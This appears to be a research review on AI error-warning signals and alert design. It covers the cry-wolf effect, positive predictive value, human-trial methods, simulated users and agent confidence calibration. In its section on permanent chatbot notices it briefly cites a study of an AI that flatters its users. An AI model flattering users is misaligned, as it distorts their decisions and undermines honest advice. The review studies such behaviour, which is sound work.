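People may lose little when a graded score becomes a warning, since they often make poor use of graded scores. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Adding a "maybe" level to the alert didn't help the pilots detect these conflicts, and in one of two experiments it made them worse at controlling the cursor.

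Extra levels may be more useful when people are busy. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an early experiment in which four-level alarms beat two-level ones only when the participants' other task was hard. The experiment had only six participants.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and positive predictive value

A warning's hit rate, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that get a warning. Its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that get one. B's warning appears on 165 of the 200 wrong answers, a hit rate of 82.5%, and on 135 of the 800 right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

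Users are more likely to notice how often a warning turns out to be justified. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, and for B it is 165 out of 300, or 55%. It depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on the warning:

PPV = (hit rate × error rate) ÷ (hit rate × error rate + false-alarm rate × accuracy)

Suppose the developer improves the AI until it is right 98% of the time, while the warning's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

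| Per 1,000 answers | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Warnings | 300 | 182 |
| Warnings on real errors | 165 | 16.5 |
| **Positive predictive value** | **55%** | **9%** |

There are now far fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to flag by mistake, so about ten out of eleven warnings are false. AUROC is unchanged because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

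For a user who loses 10 minutes to each uncaught error, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10%. For the flagged answers, that chance is now slightly below 10%. Checking all 182 would take 182 minutes and save 165, so the user should now ignore the warnings and accept every answer. This user would lose 200 minutes, compared with 650 before.

A developer who kept E's graded scores could fix this by showing the warning only on the lowest group. If that group's shares of the right and wrong answers also stay the same, there would be about 27 warnings, 32% of them correct, and the user would lose 142 minutes instead of 200. The actual results could be worse, because the errors that remain in a better AI may be the hardest to detect.

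Air traffic control has the same problem. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) analysed software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. In the best test runs, the software's false-alarm rate was only 3.5%, but about four out of five alerts were false because very few pairs of aircraft were in conflict.

### How an ideal user responds to a warning

Most users have some sense of which answers look wrong, so they have to combine a warning with their own suspicion. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much an ideal user could gain from combining the two. They used signal detection theory, which represents suspicion as a number that is higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, with some overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations,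 is called the sensitivity, or d'. It is the separation in Li and Steyvers's formula.

A warning's sensitivity follows from its hit rate and false-alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. B's warning has a d' of about 1.9.

The user treats an answer as wrong when their suspicion is above a cutoff. A warning should lower the cutoff, so that milder suspicion is enough, and silence should raise it. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the user and the aid both have a d' of 1, and a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm. Suspicion averages 0.5 for wrong answers and −0.5 for right ones. The best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after a warning, and 0.31 after silence.

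Silence moves the cutoff further than a warning does because this aid warns often. Warnings appear on 79% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones, so a warning slightly less than doubles the odds of an error, while silence cuts them by almost two thirds. These changes depend only on the aid, so experts and novices should treat a warning as equally strong evidence, even though they start with different levels of knowledge.

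Meyer and Kuchar computed the best combined sensitivity for many pairs of users and aids, then found a formula that comes close to it:

d'eff = √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A)

Here d'H is the user's sensitivity and d'A is the aid's. The table shows the results for a user with a sensitivity of 1. Without the aid, this user would be right 69% of the time if half of all answers were wrong.

| Aid's d' | Best combined d' | Formula's estimate | Best combined d' with a graded score | User's accuracy with the warning |
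|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 85% |

*The last three columns are new calculations from Meyer and Kuchar's model.*

The weak aid barely helps the user. The strong aid helps a great deal, but it would be right 84% of the time alone, so the user adds almost nothing to it. The user and aid together beat the better of the two by the most when both are equally good. In that case, replacing the graded score with a warning loses about a quarter of the possible gain.

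The formula breaks down for very weak aids. If the aid's sensitivity is less than 0.3 times the user's, the formula implies that even an ideal user does worse with the aid, which is impossible because that user could ignore it. The exact results are upper limits because they assume that the aid's evidence is independent of the user's, and a warning helps less if it mostly catches errors the user would spot anyway.

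### Giving a warning the wrong weight

A user who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse than they would without it. Suppose the user in the table treats the aid with a sensitivity of 0.5 as if its sensitivity were 2. According to the model, their accuracy falls from 69% to 64%. Ignoring the aid would have been a much smaller mistake, because it could have raised their accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. With a strong aid, the danger is trusting it too little, because the user then does worse than the aid alone.

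In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) observed both mistakes in an experiment with 80 students. The students used pictures of bars to judge whether products were faulty, first alone and then with an aid that recommended rejecting or passing each product. The experiment used two aids, one worse at the task than the students and one better. After training, half the students continued to get feedback on every decision.

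| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 1.05 | 2.6 |
| Students alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Students with the aid, no feedback | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Students with the aid and feedback | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Best possible combination | 1.9 | 2.9 |

*All figures are sensitivities (d'). The last row is a new calculation from Meyer and Kuchar's formula.*

The weak aid made students perform worse, and feedback didn't help. Students always worked alone first, so tiredness could explain part of the drop, but students with the strong aid had the same schedule and improved. Students trusted the weak aid less than their own judgement but still followed it to some extent. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel that both should contribute, regardless of which is better.

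### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means assuming all is well when there is no warning. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) describe over-compliance as accepting every alert without confirming it, and over-reliance as failing to monitor the situation because no alarm has sounded. For a user of signal B, over-reliance is the more harmful mistake if errors are serious, because 35 errors come without a warning.

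False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Schuler pooled experiments in which people used an alarm while doing another task, and the results broadly fit this prediction. People were more likely to comply without checking when the PPV was higher (a regression coefficient of 0.74), and more likely to rely on silence without checking when a larger share of silences were correct (0.89). As alarms or silences became less accurate, people looked at the underlying information more often.

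However, the two effects are not fully separate. Schuler describes a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, who gave people aids that were right 60% of the time. An aid whose only errors were misses reduced reliance, while one whose only errors were false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms may do more damage to trust because people notice them. Someone who checks a flagged answer and finds nothing wrong knows immediately that the warning was false, but may never discover an error that had no warning.

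Wickens and Colcombe found that extra false alarms can be worthwhile. They compared an alert that produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses with one that produced four false alarms for every miss. Pilots using the second alert detected traffic conflicts much better (sensitivity of 3.38 versus 1.89), and their error on the cursor task was about 11% lower. A likely reason for the better cursor control is that they trusted that no alert meant no conflict, so they spent less time watching the traffic.

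The improvement in detection is harder to explain. The second alert was only slightly more sensitive than the first, and a different group of 12 pilots used each one. About half the events were real conflicts, so about 70% of the second alert's warnings were correct. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending the result to situations where real events are rare and most alarms are false.

### The cry-wolf effect

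People tend to ignore an alarm or respond to it late after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler reviews a 2014 series of experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose sensitivity never changed. The researchers varied the PPV from 10% to 90% by changing how common real faults were, as in the example of the improving AI.

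When participants could not check an alarm, many ignored alarms with a low PPV. Some ignored at least 90% of them, but only when the PPV was 50% or less. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. Giving them more to do on their other task made them ignore alarms again.

People also tend towards probability matching, which means acting on warnings about as often as the warnings are right. If 55% of B's warnings are right, a user who matches checks 55% of the flagged answers. Since each uncaught error loses 10 minutes, the user should check every flagged answer, which brings the total to 650 minutes, including the time lost to errors B didn't flag. With the same warnings, matching brings the total to about 1,260 minutes, which is worse than having no signal and checking every answer.

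### Is there a minimum reliability?

A widely cited estimate is that an aid needs to be right about 70% of the time to be better than none. Rein and colleagues explain that Wickens and Dixon reached this figure in 2007 from 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid helped or harmed, then fitted a line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 0.75.

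When Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the size of each effect, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed from harm to benefit at 0.65, with a much wider confidence interval (0.39 to 0.72). Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point. The evidence that better aids help more is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular minimum.

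A single minimum also conflicts with Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, in which an aid's benefit depends on how good the user is without it. Wiczorek and Meyer's weak aid was right 70% of the time but still made people perform worse, because they were more accurate than the aid.

Reliability is also a poor measure when errors are rare, because it counts every correct absence of a warning as well as every correct warning. If the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, B's reliability stays at 83% while its PPV falls from 55% to 9%. When the AI is right 98% of the time, a signal that never gave a warning would be 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the air traffic software. Its best reliability was 96% if they counted every pair of aircraft that correctly got no alert, and 19% if they counted none. Across the 12 studies, however, they found no clear relationship between PPV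 and benefit either.

A recent driving study found no benefit from warnings well above the supposed minimum. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) played warning beeps while licensed drivers looked for hazards in dashcam clips. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, but a fifth had no beep. The earliest beeps made drivers respond about 0.4 seconds sooner.

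In the second experiment, half the clips had no hazard, so false alarms were possible. Beeps that were correct on 80% of clips no longer made drivers faster or more accurate at detecting real hazards. Beeps that were correct on 50% of clips carried no information and didn't help either.

The uninformative beeps also did no measurable harm to hazard detection, which is a better result than the theory of a minimum predicts. Drivers were already about 93% accurate at locating hazards, so they had little to gain from any warning. The number of false alarms may matter too. Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20 in a session, while drivers heard eight or fewer in several simulator studies where false alarms did little damage.

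### What interruptions cost

A warning also takes time to notice and consider, before any check. If that takes 15 seconds per warning, B's 300 warnings use up 75 of the 350 minutes they save.

Hospitals have the most experience with this problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviews 67 studies of devices that monitor patients continuously. The devices consistently helped staff recognise earlier that a patient was getting worse, but results for length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. Nurses also faced too many alarms and alert fatigue, which means they paid less attention to alerts as the alerts accumulated. Shaw and colleagues treat alert fatigue as a matter of trust and professional judgement as well as workload. They didn't grade the quality of the studies, so the review is better evidence that alert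 fatigue is common than of how much harm it does.

Even correct alerts can be a burden. Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022) point out in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* that the usual counts give full credit to every true alarm, although a second alarm for the same event may only interrupt. They propose "snoozing", which suppresses further alarms for a while after one sounds. This can remove false and redundant alarms without missing more events. Similarly, if an AI agent uses the same doubtful figure in ten places, one warning may be enough.

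Handler and colleagues also show that the same predictions can have different consequences in different workflows. Suppose a program predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. If it assigns beds automatically, a missed case can send a very ill patient to an ordinary ward. If doctors assign the beds and the program alerts them only when it disagrees with their choice of an ordinary ward, a missed case leaves the doctor's decision unchanged. This design also avoids interrupting doctors who have already chosen intensive care.

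### Choosing the threshold

The natural starting point is to show a warning whenever the chance of an error exceeds the user's decision threshold, the point at which a check is worth the time. Considering the warning also takes time, which raises the best threshold. If a check takes one minute and an uncaught error loses the user 10 minutes, the threshold is 10%. If each warning also takes 15 seconds to consider, the threshold for showing one rises to 12.5%.

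PPV is an average over all warnings, so an acceptable PPV doesn't guarantee that the threshold is right. Suppose each uncaught error loses the user 2 minutes, so checking an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 50%. A warning on E's two lower groups has a PPV of 55%, but 200 of the 300 flagged answers have only a 40% chance of being wrong. Leaving those 200 out of the warning would save the user another 40 minutes.

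The best threshold also depends on how people respond. The table compares users who check every flagged answer with users who match probabilities.

| Answers with a warning | Warnings | Positive predictive value | Errors caught by checking every warning | Errors caught by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.15 | 100 | 85% | 85 | 72 |
| Scores of 0.15 and 0.60 | 300 | 55% | 165 | 91 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 40 |

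If users check every warning, more warnings catch more errors. If users instead match how often they check to how often the warnings are right, additional warnings catch more errors at first and then fewer, because each new false alarm makes users less likely to check the true ones. Developers who set a low threshold to be safe may therefore catch fewer errors than they would with a moderate one. Matching is probably a pessimistic assumption when checks are easy, given what Manzey and colleagues found, but a realistic one for busy people.

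### From alarms to AI answers

In most alarm experiments, people monitor a stream of events, often while doing something else. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually stop and check it, which should weaken the cry-wolf effect. Someone supervising several AI agents is more like a chemical plant operator, and may start ignoring warnings as their workload grows.

Typical signals for language models are about as sensitive as the weaker aids in this research. The AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues reviewed correspond to sensitivities of about 0.7 to 1.5, if the scores are normally distributed. Wiczorek and Meyer's weak aid, at 1.05, is in the middle of that range. An expert who spots the AI's errors well could therefore do worse with such a warning than without it. A novice who can't tell fluent wrong answers from right ones has more to gain, because even a moderate signal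 is better than their own judgment.

Over-reliance on silence may also be harder to correct with AI answers, because users often get no feedback on the answers they accept.

Many chatbots instead carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. As a warning, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its sensitivity is zero, and even people who take it seriously can't use it to decide which answers to check. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flatters its users and found that they changed how people saw the AI but not how much its advice influenced them. Flattery is a different problem from factual error, so this result may not apply to notices about mistakes.

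## How should a signal be tested before it is shown to users?

Researchers usually test a new signal on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An AI answers the questions, the signal scores each answer, and researchers compute measures such as ECE or AUROC. These tests are called offline because nobody uses the signal to make a decision. They are fast and cheap, but the questions often differ from those users ask, and the results don't show whether the signal helps anyone.

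### What current benchmarks cover

Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 methods and found 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers had used. Seventeen covered question answering or common sense, although a study they cite found that only 6.3% of real chatbot requests were factual questions. Fifteen were multiple choice, which guarantees that the right answer is among the options.

They judged the benchmarks by four criteria, which come from research on AI explanations.

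| Criterion | Benchmarks that meet it |
|---|---|
| Connected to a real task where someone might want an AI's help | 6 of 22 |
| Connected to a real task, with realistic questions | 5 of 22 |
| Demanding for people | 9 of 22 |
| Real task, realistic questions and demanding | 2 of 22 |
| Bad decisions could cause harm | 0 of 22 |

The two benchmarks that meet the first three criteria both use questions from real Google searches. One popular benchmark that does not meet them consists of grade-school mathematics problems, which most users could solve themselves. These judgments are partly subjective. For instance, neither of the two benchmarks that contain medical questions counts as high-stakes.

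Nineteen of the 40 methods learn from answers already marked right or wrong, but only 10 of these had been tested under distribution shift, meaning on questions unlike the training questions. This gap is serious because a signal can work well on one kind of question and fail on another, as the probes trained on mathematics did. Developers should therefore test a signal on a sample of their own users' questions and repeat the test when those questions change.

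### A trial with three groups

Even a better benchmark can't show how people will respond to the signal. Devic and colleagues call for studies that compare three groups. One sees the AI's answers and the signal, one sees only the answers, and one has no AI. If participants are assigned at random, the difference in results between the first two groups is the signal's realised gain.

Leaving out the group that sees only the AI's answers can make a signal look far better than it is. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 75% with the AI's answers, and 76% with both the answers and the signal. Without the answers-only group, the whole 16-point gain could be mistaken for the effect of the signal, which added only 1 point.

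A fourth group could see the same scores shuffled among the answers. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people did better when they saw the AI's verdict with random highlighting than when they saw the verdict alone. The highlighting contained no information, but it may have made people trust the AI, which was much better at the task than they were. The shuffled scores would show whether a real signal helps in the same way.

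The test should also use participants and an AI that resemble those in the setting where the signal will be used. Raees and Papangelis found that about a third of the studies they reviewed used a simulated AI, and they warn that crowd workers are a limited substitute for the people who would use the system.

A display's effect on people's accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a display makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right. Their accuracy stays the same if half the AI's answers are wrong, but rises by 3 points if the AI is right 80% of the time. Researchers who include extra errors to save time should therefore reweight the results to match the AI's normal error rate.

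### What to measure

Researchers should judge a signal mainly by how accurate people's final decisions are or, when some mistakes are worse than others, by how much total harm those decisions cause. They should also record how long people take, which answers they check, and how often they accept right answers and wrong answers.

Agreement with the AI can't replace these measures. Someone who follows signal B perfectly accepts 700 of the 1,000 answers, checks the other 300 and spends 650 minutes. Someone who accepts 700 answers at random also makes 300 checks, but accepts about 140 errors and spends 1,700 minutes. Their overall acceptance rates are the same, so the difference appears only when acceptance is measured separately for right and wrong answers. The first user accepts 17.5% of the wrong answers, and the second accepts 70%.

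If participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can also measure how often the AI corrects them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one such measure, the share of cases in which people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Researchers also need to measure how often people abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

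Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decision accuracy because the right level of trust depends on how reliable the AI is. A good signal should lower people's trust in an unreliable AI. Confidence can also change without decisions improving. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the single score and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers, but neither made them reliably more accurate.

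### Missing information or misused information?

A disappointing trial can mean that the signal contains too little information or that people use it badly. To separate the two, researchers can calculate how well an ideal user would have done with the same signal.

Suppose people in a trial of signal B spend an average of 900 minutes on the 1,000 answers. They check 260 of the 300 low-scoring answers and 140 of the 700 high-scoring ones.

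| Who decides | Low-score answers checked | High-score answers checked | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user of a perfect signal | 165 | 35 | 200 |
| Ideal user of B | 300 | 0 | 650 |
| Ideal user of B who has to make 400 checks | 300 | 100 | 700 |
| People in the trial | 260 | 140 | 900 |
| Anyone who checks everything | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

People using B spend 700 minutes more than they would with a perfect signal. Of these, 450 are due to information that B lacks, so only a better signal could save that time. The other 250 are due to people misusing B, which training or a clearer display might reduce.

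Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide misuse into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, researchers calculate how well an ideal user would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the participants did. Their users choose between their own answer and the AI's, but the method also works when users choose whether to accept the AI's answer or check it.

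In the example, an ideal user who had to make 400 checks would spend 700 minutes. Making too many checks therefore wastes 50 minutes, and checking the wrong answers wastes 200. Telling these people to check less wouldn't help much, because their main problem is choosing which answers to check.

Separating how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on can change a study's conclusion. In a 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law-school admission questions and suggested that explanations hadn't improved results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this did little harm and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

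*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) divides misuse differently, into belief loss and optimisation loss. Belief loss arises when people fail to tell different cases apart. Optimisation loss arises when they tell the cases apart but draw the wrong conclusion or choose the wrong action.

A user who takes Signal C's scores at face value separates the two groups of answers perfectly but still accepts every answer. This wastes 1,350 minutes, all of which are optimisation loss.

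Because the user treats every answer alike, researchers who recorded only actions would wrongly attribute part of the loss to a failure to tell the groups apart. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest also asking participants for their beliefs when there are only a few possible actions.

The ideal user's performance can be overestimated if every case in a trial is unique, because a calculation based on the same cases can treat each outcome as if the ideal user could have predicted it. People then seem to misuse far more information than they actually do. Guo and colleagues propose a cautious second estimate that groups similar cases and tests the result on data held back from the calculation. The problem is minor for a signal with only a few possible scores, unless the ideal user also receives everything else that participants could see.

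### Checking the design before the trial

Researchers can calculate the ideal user's advantage before they recruit anyone. For example, Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people use a forecast to decide whether to salt a parking lot. They lose 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze, and 100 if they don't salt and it does. The average forecast temperature is always 5 °C, but the uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing ranges from 0.6% to 15.9%.

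Without a forecast, the best decision is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points on average. An ideal user who sees the uncertainty loses 5.69 points. A display that shows only the average temperature does not help with this decision, however clear it is.

The calculation also shows that the incentives are weak. If participants earn $1 per decision and lose a cent per point, reading the forecast perfectly raises their average pay from 92.0 cents to 94.3 cents. Many people might reasonably not make the effort, and the researchers could mistake their lack of effort for a problem with the display.

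The same check would rule out a trial of signal B in which the user loses 30 minutes for each uncaught error, because even an ideal user would gain nothing from the signal.

### The case for offline metrics

There are strong practical reasons to use offline metrics. Researchers can compare hundreds of signals on the same answers in a day, and other teams can repeat the test exactly. Trials with people are much slower. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. Testing ten signals would take more than 4,000 people.

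Devic and colleagues reply that researchers in a young field can commit to the wrong goal if they rely on convenient measures. They compare the field with research on AI explanations, which became more focused on people after studies found that explanations sometimes made decisions worse. They also cite a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a healthcare software company. The tool performed poorly in hospitals, and staff trusted it so little that they tried to minimise its role. These examples show that skipping human tests is risky, but not that every version of a signal needs a human test.

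Offline tests can first eliminate signals that would be worthless even to an ideal user, and trials can then compare the few that remain. This works only if the offline metric reflects the user's decision. *ECUASₙ* (2026), which proposes metrics that score answers and confidence together, found that the best way to compute confidence usually depended on the metric.

Offline tests can also vary the penalty for errors. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let language models answer or abstain, with 1 point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Models rarely abstained, even when the penalty was 100 points. When software applied the best threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more.

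The paper concludes that the models' confidence is often useful but that the models don't act on it. The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model's average score was still below zero, and a model that never answered would have scored zero. An offline test should therefore include the best policy that ignores the signal as a baseline.

### Simulated users

Language models that simulate users could be a compromise between benchmarks and trials. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this against an earlier study of 50 people. For questions in five subjects, participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, including a phrase that expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

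| Source of the estimate | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|
| Repeat of the human study (expected) | 3.5 points |
| Assuming no difference between subjects | 4.6 points |
| Mistral Small, the most accurate simulated user in the main comparison | 8.3 points |

Mistral Small's estimates of how often people relied on the AI were also off by 22.5 points on average. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty by reliance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87, but most of that ranking reflects the obvious fact that people rely more on an AI that sounds certain. The test included only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so newer models may do better.

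Simulated users also behave differently from real people in longer tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the AI more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

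A simulated user may also respond too little to the stakes. The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested barely changed their behaviour when the penalty for errors rose a thousandfold. They were deciding whether to give their own answers, not whether to accept another AI's, but a simulated user that responded as little to penalties would poorly predict how people use warnings when mistakes are serious.

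Simulating users with formulas is a simpler alternative. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) simulates people whose confidence equals their chance of being right, plus or minus a constant. Such users aren't realistic, but the assumptions are explicit and easy to change. Developers can use formulas to find which habits would make a signal harmful, and then test whether real users have those habits.

### When does an offline metric predict human gains?

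Devic and colleagues want researchers to test whether metrics such as ECE and the Brier score predict how well people perform with AI. They point to automatic summarization, where the ROUGE metric gained credibility because its scores agreed with people's judgments. In translation, BLEU scores sometimes agreed poorly with people's judgments, which encouraged researchers to develop new metrics.

To show that a metric predicts how much error-prediction signals improve decisions, trials would have to test many signals on the same AI answers. If each signal came with a different AI, the metric could seem to predict better decisions only because the more accurate AIs also had better scores. A useful metric would predict which signals improve decisions most, including for signals and tasks that were not used to choose the metric.

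The best metric may depend on the users' experience. The table shows the minutes saved per 1,000 answers when each uncaught error wastes 10 minutes of the user's time.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Saved by users who believe the scores | Saved by users who have learned what they mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal B | 0 | 0.83 | 0.108 | 350 | 350 |
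| Signal C | 0.169 | 0.83 | 0.175 | −1,000 | 350 |

The Brier score ranks the signals correctly for new users, and AUROC ranks them correctly for experienced ones. ECE doesn't rank them correctly for either group, because it can't separate A from B. A metric that predicts gains in a short trial without feedback might therefore fail to predict them for people who use the same signal every day.

Another approach is to measure the forecasts that readers make. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) calls a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This is closer to what users need than the calibration of a hidden score, but readers' forecasts, like signal A, can be calibrated and still contain little information.

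### Signals for agents

Agents need a different test because a score can be accurate at each step but wrong about the whole task. Lin and colleagues propose asking the agent at several checkpoints how likely it is to complete the task, then comparing its estimates with the final outcome. They call this measure trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE).

A single calibration figure for all steps can hide large errors in opposite directions. A Qwen model that answered 300 questions by searching for documents had an overall calibration error (TC-ECE) of 0.125. On average, its confidence estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all steps together cut the overall error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average gap at each step, including its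 direction.

They found growing overconfidence in all four of their tests. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate.

| Model | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Document search | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Document search | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Simulated household tasks | −12 points | +42 points |
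| Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated household tasks | +30 points | +83 points |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Still, Gemini completed more of the search tasks than the Qwen model but was worse calibrated.

Lin and colleagues also compare each signal with a forecast based only on how many steps the agent has taken. On the household tasks, this forecast had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the agent's own estimate had 0.53. Unsuccessful runs tended to continue until the 50-step limit, so the step count was a good warning of failure. For Gemini's searches, the step count was useless and the agent's estimate was better.

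The comparison must not use the total length of the run, which nobody knows until it ends. Researchers should also calculate margins of error from whole runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome. The Qwen search test had 954 checkpoints but only 300 independent results.

The timing of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. In the household runs where Qwen3.5-9B made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average. The agent's stated confidence in that mistaken action averaged 86%, and only 10% of these runs succeeded. A warning at the end of the run would have come too late to save most of the work.

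A high risk of failure doesn't always justify an interruption, because some mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, are much easier to undo than others, such as emailing the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue.

Their experiments didn't include people, so they don't show whether users would intervene well. To measure this, a trial could randomly pause the agent for the user's review at some moments and let it continue at others with similar predicted risk. Comparing the final results, including the time users spent, would show when a warning is worth the interruption.
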